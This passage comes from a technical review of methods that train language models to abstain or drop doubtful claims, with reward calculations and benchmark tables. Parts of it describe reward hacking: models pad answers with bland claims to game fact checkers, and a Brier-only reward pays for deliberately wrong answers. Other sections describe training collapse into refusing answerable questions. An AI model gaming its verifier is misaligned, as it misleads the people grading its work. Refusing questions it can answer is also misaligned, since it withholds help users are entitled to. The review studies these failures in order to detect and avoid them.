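| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains a model to maximize. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, which corresponds to the 75% threshold, the model trained with +0.5 scores 3.1 points per hundred questions and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6.

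In this experiment, changing the reward changed coverage by 18 percentage points. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, a different group, Zhang and colleagues, retrained TruthRL with several abstention rewards on other models and questions, but its coverage barely changed.

### One update by hand

Terven and colleagues use the τ scale for their reward. Suppose τ is 0.85 and the model responds four times to the question about Marlow's retirement. One answer is right, two are wrong and one response is "I don't know". The mean reward is

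(0.15 − 0.85 − 0.85 + 0) / 4 = −0.3875.

Subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.15 | +0.5375 |
| Wrong answer | −0.85 | −0.4625 |
| Wrong answer | −0.85 | −0.4625 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.3875 |

The update makes the right answer more likely, and the abstention too, but by less. Terven and colleagues actually subtract the average of the other three rewards instead of the average of all four, which only multiplies every advantage by 4/3.

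An abstention has a positive advantage whenever fewer than 85% of the answers in its group are right. If the other three responses had all been right, the mean would have been 0.1125 and the abstention's advantage −0.1125. So on average, the updates push the model toward the threshold rule.

But this works only if the model sometimes abstains. Suppose all four responses are answers, one right and three wrong. The rewards are 0.15 and three times −0.85, with a mean of −0.6, so the advantages are +0.75 and three times −0.25. With τ at 0.5, the rewards would be 0.5 and three times −0.5, and the advantages would be exactly the same. In general, let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c̄ be the share of right answers in the group. The advantage is then

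(c − τ) − (c̄ − τ) = c − c̄.

The penalty cancels out, so the update trains the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, just as training for accuracy alone would, but not to abstain. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though it should decline such questions most often.

On the λ scale, a larger penalty increases the size of the advantages in such a group but doesn't change their signs. Some algorithms also divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference in size.

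Groups without an abstention are common early in training. A model that abstains 2% of the time will produce no abstention in 92% of groups of four, or 85% of groups of eight. Developers can make abstentions more frequent by telling the model in the prompt that it may abstain, or by starting with some supervised examples.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in four ways to test whether larger groups, more varied thresholds or a reward that follows the stated threshold would help. None of these changes brought consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions and 252 updates, so a longer run might have done better.

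### One model for each penalty

Reinforced Hesitation, the method of Mohamadi and colleagues, uses the λ scale for its reward and trains a separate model for each penalty. The first experiments used Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth.

Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so it had learned to tell easier puzzles from harder ones. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

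About 80 steps into training, the model with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the harder ones.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. From their reported rates, the score per hundred problems under three different penalties works out as follows:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
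|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these models did best under the penalty it was trained with. Across the full set of five penalties, though, this held for only three. Under the other two, a model trained with a neighbouring penalty did best.

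A single model that reads the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient than separate models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by drawing the penalty at random for each problem. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model trained throughout with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better.

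Several models can be arranged in a cascade, where each problem goes first to the most cautious model and, if it abstains, to the next most cautious. On the mathematics problems, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the model without a penalty got 91.1% right, but used about ten times as many calls. Ending the cascade with a model that never abstains brings back many errors. The full cascade got 10.0% of problems wrong, while stopping before the last model reduced that to 6.9% and left 4.6% unanswered.

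Asking the same model again after it abstains has a similar effect. On the puzzles, allowing the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised the share it got right from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. These figures imply that wrong or badly formatted responses rose from about 3% to about 7%, so a user who keeps retrying partly undoes the training.

### How training can slide into refusing everything

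The threshold rule gives the best policy for a system that can choose any policy, but training can only change a model's current policy in small steps. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that those steps can produce a model that refuses every question, including those it can answer.

Suppose that λ is 4.5, so the model should answer when it is more than 82% likely to be right. Of every 100 training questions, 80 are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20 are easy, with a 95% chance. Answering a hard question has an expected score of −3.125 and answering an easy one +0.725. The collapse then goes like this:

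1. The model starts by answering nearly everything, which loses about 2.4 points per question.
2. The updates make it less likely to answer. This should happen only for hard questions, but the same weights help decide whether to answer the easy ones. The hard questions exert far more total force, so they drag the easy ones down with them.
3. As the model answers less, it gets less evidence that answering an easy question pays. If it answers once in 10,000 attempts, nearly every group of eight responses consists of eight refusals. All of them score 0, no response beats the average, and the weights hardly change.
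4. The average reward rises from −2.4 toward 0 all the while, so the training curve looks like a success. The best possible policy would score only 0.145, which means that a model that refuses everything has already made about 94% of the possible improvement.

To guard against such drift, developers usually add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed from those of the original model. But this penalty stops pulling the model back when the reward signal disappears.

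To see why, let v be the number that determines the model's probability of answering, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and let v₀ be its original value. If q is the chance that an answer would be right and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the force on v for one question is

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)].

The first two terms in the square brackets are the expected score of answering, and the last pulls the model back toward the original. The factor in front multiplies both, and is about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time, 0.01 at 1%, and 0.0001 at 0.01%. At 0.01%, the expected score on an easy question still favours answering and the model is far from the original, but both effects are about a thousand times weaker than at the start.

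The KL penalty is also too small to rule out refusing everything. If the original model answered each question 88% of the time, the penalty for total refusal is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. At a typical β of 0.01, that is 0.02 points, while total refusal gains more than two points. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the new one, would prevent this, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

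In this theory, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share the weights that determine whether to answer (through a signal of limited range), and abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. If each question had its own setting, the model would end up close to the threshold rule.

### How normalization can move the threshold

GRPO, the algorithm TruthRL uses, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When answers are rare, this changes the rule the model learns.

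Consider a group of eight responses with seven refusals and one answer whose reward is r. The mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.65.

It is +2.65 if the answer is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Errors now count as much as right answers, so the break-even point is 50%. With λ at 4.5, the developer wanted the model to abstain when its chance of being right was below 82%, but the updates encourage it to answer even when that chance is, say, 60%.

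This happens only while the model answers less than about once per group. When answers become more common, the designed penalty takes effect again and pushes the other way. For questions between 50% and 82%, Che and colleagues predict that the model settles at an answer rate that depends on group size. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the threshold where it should be but doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every response has the same reward, a common way to save computation, doesn't prevent it either.

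### Tests of the theory

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy trivia questions, much like the one above. The model had to begin each response with either a token that started an answer or one that refused, so the researchers could read off its exact probability of answering.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1 throughout, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the drop on the easy ones.

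The larger Qwen2.5-7B had only one run. It answered less often at the start, attempting about half of the questions it could get right, and it also collapsed within ten steps. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, the median was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%. The theory allows for such a late recovery but predicts that it can take extremely long.

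Che and colleagues tested two models from the same family on questions with short answers, and they built the mixture to lose points. They didn't test refusals written in free text, where no single token determines whether the model abstains. Their proofs also don't fully cover ordinary language models, including the ones they tested, which use the same weights to answer and to decide whether to answer.

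Other results show that losing points on average does not always lead to collapse. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the two-way reward and without documents, it got only 35% of CRAG questions right, though it answered nearly all of them. Answering everything would therefore have lost points at λ = 1, yet with TruthRL's reward the model still answered a third of the questions. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training questions may have been easy enough, particularly with retrieved documents. That may be right for some of the runs, but it does not seem to explain this one.

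Reinforced Hesitation gives mixed support. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty was right 84% of the time, so answering everything would lose points overall at penalties above about 5.3 (0.84 / 0.16). The models trained with penalties of 5 or less learned to abstain selectively. The model with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed but recovered, and the model with a penalty of 20 collapsed and did not recover. On the mathematics problems, the same calculation gives a limit of 7.8, but the model with a penalty of 10 still answered two-thirds of them.

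### Spotting a collapse

A developer can check for the danger before training by forcing the model to answer a sample of the training questions and comparing its accuracy with the threshold λ/(1 + λ). If the accuracy is lower, answering every question loses points, and training will probably begin by pushing the model toward refusal. The developer can avoid this by lowering the penalty or adding questions that the model can answer.

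The average reward is a poor guide during training because it rises both when a model is learning which questions to answer and when it is collapsing into refusing them all. Refusing everything earns zero, so a reward that climbs to zero and levels off there is a warning sign. A model that has learned to choose its questions well should score above zero.

The most direct test for collapse uses questions that the model reliably gets right and that are kept out of the training data. The developer tracks how often the model answers them and occasionally forces it to answer. If it rarely answers but is still right when forced, it has collapsed into abstaining rather than lost knowledge. A low overall answer rate is not enough to show collapse, because that rate should fall when most of the questions are hard.

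If nearly every group in the training logs consists entirely of refusals, the model has stopped learning from the reward. The gradient of the reward, which sets the size and direction of each update, was zero in Che and colleagues' collapsed 1.5B models. At the same step, it was 108 in the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions.

It is harder to know how long to wait for a model to recover. The puzzle model with a penalty of 10 recovered in about 220 steps, Qwen2.5-7B took thousands, and the 1.5B models had not recovered when their runs ended. Someone who looks at only one early checkpoint can therefore mistake a temporary crisis for a permanent one.

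### Training a confidence report instead

As a remedy, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a probability c that its answer is right. When the model is in use, an external selector compares c with a threshold and shows "I don't know" if c is too low. Because the threshold is applied outside the model, the same model can serve users with different thresholds.

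To train the report, they use the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 70%. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of

1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79,

while reporting 1 gives 0.70 and reporting 0 gives 0.30.

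If a developer uses the Brier score alone as the reward, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but one that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence scores a perfect 1. The reward therefore needs a bonus for right answers. Che and colleagues use a bonus of 2, which raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1. They show that with any bonus above 1, a model earns the most reward by answering as accurately as possible.

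This training avoids the trap because a wrong report doesn't stop the training signal that corrects it. If the model reports 0 on questions it gets right 90% of the time, training pushes the report upward with a strength of 2 × (0.9 − 0), or 1.8. The push shrinks only as the report approaches 0.9. The model also keeps answering, so the grader always has an answer to grade.

In three runs with the 1.5B model, coverage on the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The Brier error, the average of (Y − c)², fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. The single run with the 7B model did much better, with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier error of 0.05.

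These reports came from a small component that reads the model's internal state. Che and colleagues didn't test a model that states its confidence in words, and they cite research finding that such statements reflect the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained to state its confidence. The two did equally well when there was no penalty for errors, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher at every other penalty, especially the large ones. A confidence report is the safer choice when collapse is likely, but it doesn't always beat abstention training that works.

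### How often the leading models abstain

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall described earlier, measures how released models behave, not how their developers trained them. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Scores have risen a great deal since then. These are the approximate rates for four models in 2026, with the last column calculated from the others:

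| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 66% or less | Below 5% | About a third or more |

Based on Artificial Analysis' standings, Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, got at most about 66% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, and its net score was no higher than the third-place score of 64. With a larger share of right answers, it would have scored above 64. Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's lead over its predecessors is not due to an easier test.

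According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on the first version, 44 against 43 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, so it answered at most about 21% of questions wrongly and left at least 14% without a full answer.

Fable 5.1 abstained less often than Fable 5, but its net score was no higher. According to Anthropic's system card for another of its models, Mythos 5.1, that model also abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to documents. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

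Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon suit different uses. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right.

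## Using claim checks as the training signal

A short question has one answer to grade, but a biography contains dozens of claims, and a model that refuses to write it also withholds the claims it would have gotten right. A developer can instead check claims during training and use the results to train the model to leave out doubtful ones. The finished model then does this without a separate verifier.

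### Training on answers with the errors removed

Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, build their training examples from the model's own answers:

1. They show the pretrained model four example questions with answers, then sample five answers to a new question.
2. They split each answer into fragments. These are atomic claims in a biography, reasoning steps in mathematics and lines in a program.
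3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, finds the wrong fragments by comparing them with a Wikipedia article or a worked solution.
4. They choose one of the five answers and remove the errors. In a biography, they delete each wrong claim. In mathematics, medicine and code, where later steps may depend on earlier ones, they cut everything from the first error onward and write "Unsure from here".
5. They fine-tune the model on the edited answers.

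If the model wrote that Edith Marlow studied in Leeds and retired in 1978, when she actually retired in 1987, the edited answer would keep only the claim about Leeds. Training on edited answers teaches the model partial abstention, which means giving the facts it knows and omitting the rest.

The choice in step 4 determines how cautious the model becomes. The five answers are ranked by their share of correct fragments. A lower-ranked answer has less left after editing, so training on it teaches the model to write less. For Saint Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious setting kept only his date of death. The most generous setting also kept his approximate year of birth, his feast day and the fact that he was a Christian saint.

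Franzmeyer and colleagues used HALT's cautious setting to train one Llama3-70B model on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and code. On average, 87% of its fragments were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. It gave only 25% of the correct fragments that full answers required, which they report as 53% of the ordinary model's completeness. Taken at face value, these averages mean that for every 100 fragments required, ordinary fine-tuning produces about 47 right and 45 wrong, and HALT about 25 right and four wrong.

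With less cautious settings, HALT's advantage depends on how one measures completeness. Franzmeyer and colleagues combine correctness and completeness in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. When they measured completeness against a full answer, HALT had the best score in seven of 16 combinations of model and task, and tied for best in one. When they measured it against what the pretrained model could already get right, HALT came first or tied for first in 15. A model that knows little can score well on this second measure with a very short answer.

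On code, abstaining from part of an answer clearly worked better than refusing the whole answer. Llama3-8B scored 0.35 with HALT and 0.05 with a method that had to answer in full or not at all. Another version of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments but marks them "Uncertain", which suits a programmer who would rather fix a faulty line than start with an incomplete program.

HALT's main weakness is that it needs a reliable reference for every training question. Even with one, the checking model mislabelled about 3% of biography claims and 15% of lines of code. Like R-Tuning's labels, the edited answers go out of date as the model changes. Each level of caution also requires a separately trained model.

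### Training a model to question its answer

VeriFY, the method in *Do I Really Know?*, turns chain-of-verification into training examples. In one example, the model is asked who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, and it answers Eisenhower. A follow-up question asks who held office in the year the strip began, and the model answers Truman. It then answers the original question again, this time with Truman, notes that its two answers conflict, and abstains. Truman is correct, so the example teaches the model to abstain after it has found the right answer.

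The model being trained supplies all the answers, while the larger Gemma-3-27B writes the follow-up questions and judges whether the first and last answers agree. Ordinary fine-tuning on this text would teach the model to abstain, but also to say "Eisenhower". The researchers therefore leave the false answer in the text but exclude it from the training loss:

loss = −Σ log P(s_j | question, earlier stages), summed over the stages s_j that contain no false answer.

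The model learns to write the follow-up question and the verdict after a false answer, without learning the false answer. A stricter version, called span masking, also excludes everything before the last false answer.

The researchers trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on examples built from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
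|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Training on refusals | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Agreement between samples | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY with span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

Training on refusals, which resembles R-Tuning, replaces each wrong answer in the training data with "I don't know". It removed more errors than VeriFY but also lost many more right answers. At these rates, VeriFY has the higher utility unless the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 3.4 points.

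The agreement check did almost as well as VeriFY here, without any training. But it was much less reliable with some small models. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 14.8% of questions correctly with the agreement check, compared with 52.2% with VeriFY.

VeriFY's main weakness is how it filters its training examples. It keeps an example only if the first answer is right and the last agrees with it, or if the first is wrong and the last disagrees. It discards examples in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. Agreement checks miss these self-consistent errors, and the model has no training examples that could teach it to catch them.

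The experiments also cover only short factual questions, and the trained model still writes out the whole check before it answers. Developers can't simply reuse the examples for another family of models. Gemma-2-9B abstained on only 1.5% of questions after being trained on examples from Qwen2.5-7B.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use reinforcement learning instead of edited examples. They took factual requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and downloaded up to ten web pages for each in advance. During training, the process has three steps:

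1. The model writes several responses to a request.
2. For each response, a search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

The third step doesn't split the response into claims, which made the reward two to four times faster to compute than one based on VeriScore. It also means a claim passes if the passages don't mention it. A response with an invented detail about an obscure person could therefore earn the full reward.

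Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and checked its long answers claim by claim. The share of unsupported claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model dropped incorrect claims. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model began to abstain. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These are relative reductions of 62% and 43%. The paper's abstract gives them as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but those figures are reductions in percentage points.

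After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%. About 60% of its answers were still wrong, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it would have scored higher by never answering. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as before training, so training had not erased the answers.

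A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, while a wrong answer earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of p and abstaining has a reward of 1, so the reward alone never favours answering. The model still answers because the KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if performance on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The developer therefore controls caution through the KL penalty and the length of training, and neither corresponds to a stated penalty for a wrong answer.

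### How a model can game a claim checker

A reward based on the share of supported claims would seem more informative than one that treats a single slip like a page of inventions. But, like FActScore, it gives the model credit for padding. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, a new claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected share whenever

(S + p) / (T + 1) > S / T, which is the same as p > S / T.

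Adding any claim that is safer than the current average therefore raises the reward, even if the claim is bland or off topic. Such padding doesn't help under the all-or-nothing reward, because an answer with a false claim scores 0 whatever is added to it, and adding a claim to a flawless answer can lower its reward but never raise it.

Chen and colleagues saw this difference when they trained the same model with VeriScore, which rewards the share of supported claims. The model learned to write general statements with little detail. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of responses, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 53.9. The two models were much closer on accuracy in long answers, where 40.6% of claims were unsupported with VeriScore and 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward. The main benefit of the all-or-nothing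 reward in long answers was that it made the model more accurate without making it less useful.

An all-or-nothing reward may also reduce the effect of small mistakes by the verifier. GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, rescales the advantages in each group, so a pair of responses that score 0.80 and 0.82 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 0 and 1. That 0.02 gap might come from one misjudged claim. With an all-or-nothing reward, two flawed responses both score 0 and neither affects the model.

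Using only two reward values does not by itself prevent gaming. Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response with a VeriScore above 0.5, but the model still learned to exploit the metric's sensitivity to style. A verifier that rated the whole response from 0 to 10 could also be gamed. A reward that judged the response as a whole and gave no partial credit did work. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, provides some support from a different task. There, rewards with a few fixed values delayed gaming compared with continuous rewards.

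The all-or-nothing reward also has a loophole. A model can earn it more often by writing less, because a shorter answer is more likely to be free of errors. When Chen and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.001 in one experiment, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

The reward can also be too rare to learn from. If each of 30 claims is 90% likely to be right, only about 4% of answers receive a reward, and 71% of groups of eight answers receive none. *SEVA* (2026) describes this problem in training a verifier whose output must have several correct parts. Typically, five to seven of every eight responses scored zero, so the method gives partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward therefore works best if the model can already produce some flawless answers or sometimes abstains.

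A perfect verifier would not prevent gaming either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to satisfy a list of criteria while their answers got worse on qualities the list left out, such as relevance, concision and factual precision. Similarly, a verifier that checks every claim correctly will still reward a biography of Marlow that hardly mentions her and is filled with true claims about the history of dyes.

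### A second test of the rewards

In May 2026, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared both rewards on other questions. Their score combines the share of claims with support and the number of supported claims, so a model can't do well just by writing less. These are the averages over five sets of questions:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
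| Abstaining on whole answers | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Reward for share of supported claims | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Labelled reasoning steps | 69.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama, but neither made much difference to Qwen, the model on which Chen and colleagues reported large gains. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured the share of wrong claims, and cutting doubtful claims improves that share more than it improves a score that also rewards detail. But the table doesn't show a clear advantage for the all-or-nothing reward. Whole-answer abstention scored low, which is further evidence that long answers need partial abstention.

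The last row is Luo and colleagues' own method, which trains on claim checks differently. They split the model's reasoning into steps, checked the claims in each step against web search results, and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to use only the reliable steps. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model labels its own reasoning steps and leaves the unreliable ones out of its answer. Answers became longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse, which suggests that the model uses the labels. But they used VeriScore for both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that metric.

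### Which gains survived an independent test

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five other training methods in October 2026. They didn't test HALT, VeriFY or the all-or-nothing reward, but the five methods use similar signals:

- FLAME and FactAlign train on the model's own responses, sorted by how well their claims check out.
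- FactGRPO mainly rewards the share of supported claims, much like the VeriScore reward above.
- KnowRL rewards right answers and, to a lesser extent, abstentions.
- FAITH adds an estimate of what the model knows to the prompt.

The team first repeated each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce the published results for any of them. FLAME still improved accuracy, but the claim that it preserves helpfulness did not hold up. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it was trained from, but the team's own training run, which left out some of the original data, lowered the score by 2.6 points.

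The accuracy gain of KnowRL's released model can mislead because the measure excludes questions the model declines. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published improvement. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

For a fair comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and tested the results on two sets of short questions and two of long answers. They used VeriScore to check the long answers against web search results. The biographies came out as follows, with precision averaged over responses:

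| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, counting only relevant claims as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it learned from short answers and wrote almost nothing. The only other significant improvement was a gain of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies, after filtering for relevance. That gain was no longer significant when full marks required 23 supported claims instead of 20. On the short questions, no method significantly beat the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18.

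FactGRPO's reward also shows that a claim checker can give an irrelevant answer a high score. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of the model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0 for relevance and 0.93 for factuality. The full reward includes a relevance term, but it is too small to change the result much.

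The reward plainly allows padding, but these runs don't show that training consistently increased it. The untrained model also wrote irrelevant claims. On biographies, the relevance filter lowered its precision by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for FactGRPO. On general requests, the filter lowered precision by 12.7 points for the untrained model and 15.3 for FactGRPO.

The runs were also small. Each method had one run on the common model. These runs updated only a small set of added weights, and FactGRPO's run used about a tenth of its published training steps. The study is good evidence that the gains don't carry over easily to a new setting, but it can't rule out larger gains with full training.

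The scores were unstable. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers, and changed their ranking. Using a different model to grade TruthfulQA changed up to a third of the verdicts. Each of these choices changed the scores more than most of the training methods did.

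Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a verifier like this supplied the reward, it would often penalize a model for true claims that the verifier failed to confirm. The easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to leave such claims out.

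## Comparing the two at the same answer rate

A system can lower its risk by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison has to give both systems the same coverage, or share of questions answered. Training determines the coverage of an abstention-trained model, while a developer can set an external selector to any coverage by moving its threshold. The evaluator therefore measures the trained model's coverage first, then sets the selector's threshold to match it.

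Suppose the model trained to abstain answers 700 of 1,000 test questions. The original model then answers all 1,000, the confidence estimator ranks those answers, and the selector releases the top 700. Both systems have 70% coverage, and the one with fewer errors among its 700 answers has the lower risk. The confidence scores only need to rank the answers, so they don't have to be calibrated. The two systems should also share a starting model, training questions and a grader, because otherwise a difference in risk could come from one of those.

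In published results, two methods sometimes happen to have nearly the same coverage, as in two comparisons from *Do I Really Know?*. On Gemma-2-9B, training with VeriFY gave a slightly lower risk than the external agreement check (11.8% against 13.2%). On Qwen2.5-7B, the agreement check gave a coverage of 61.8% and a risk of 11.2%, while training on refusals gave 60.8% and 13.0%.

### Better answers or better abstentions

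At a fixed coverage, a system can reduce its errors in only two ways. It can answer more questions correctly, or it can choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues, who published *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* in October 2026, turn this into an exact formula. They compare what happens to each question before and after a method is applied to the same model. If r₀ is the share of questions that the original model gets wrong and c is the coverage, then

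risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans measures how much the answers improve. It is the number of wrong answers that become right, minus the number of right answers that become wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that are justified, meaning the original model got the question wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, the model answers 700 questions, with a net 50 wrong answers corrected, and 250 of its 300 abstentions are justified. That leaves 400 − 50 − 250 = 100 errors among 700 answers, a risk of 14.3%. In the formula, r₀/c is 57.1%, G_ans is 50/700, or 7.1%, and G_dis is 250/300, or 83.3%:

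57.1% − 7.1% − (0.3/0.7) × 83.3% = 14.3%.

A selector on the original model doesn't change the answers, so its G_ans is zero. With 250 justified abstentions, it would leave 150 errors, a risk of 21.4%. To match the trained model, all 300 of its abstentions would have to be on questions the original model got wrong.

Better abstentions lower risk more when coverage is low. Raising G_dis by one percentage point lowers risk by 0.43 points at 70% coverage and by four points at 20% coverage.

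The formula uses the original model's answers to score abstentions, so an abstention can count as justified even if the trained model would have answered correctly.

### Selectors against trained models

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which was built to reason at length before answering. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (a collection of real Google searches) without access to documents. They trained separate models for each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, using R-Tuning, TruthRL and a newer method called UCPO.

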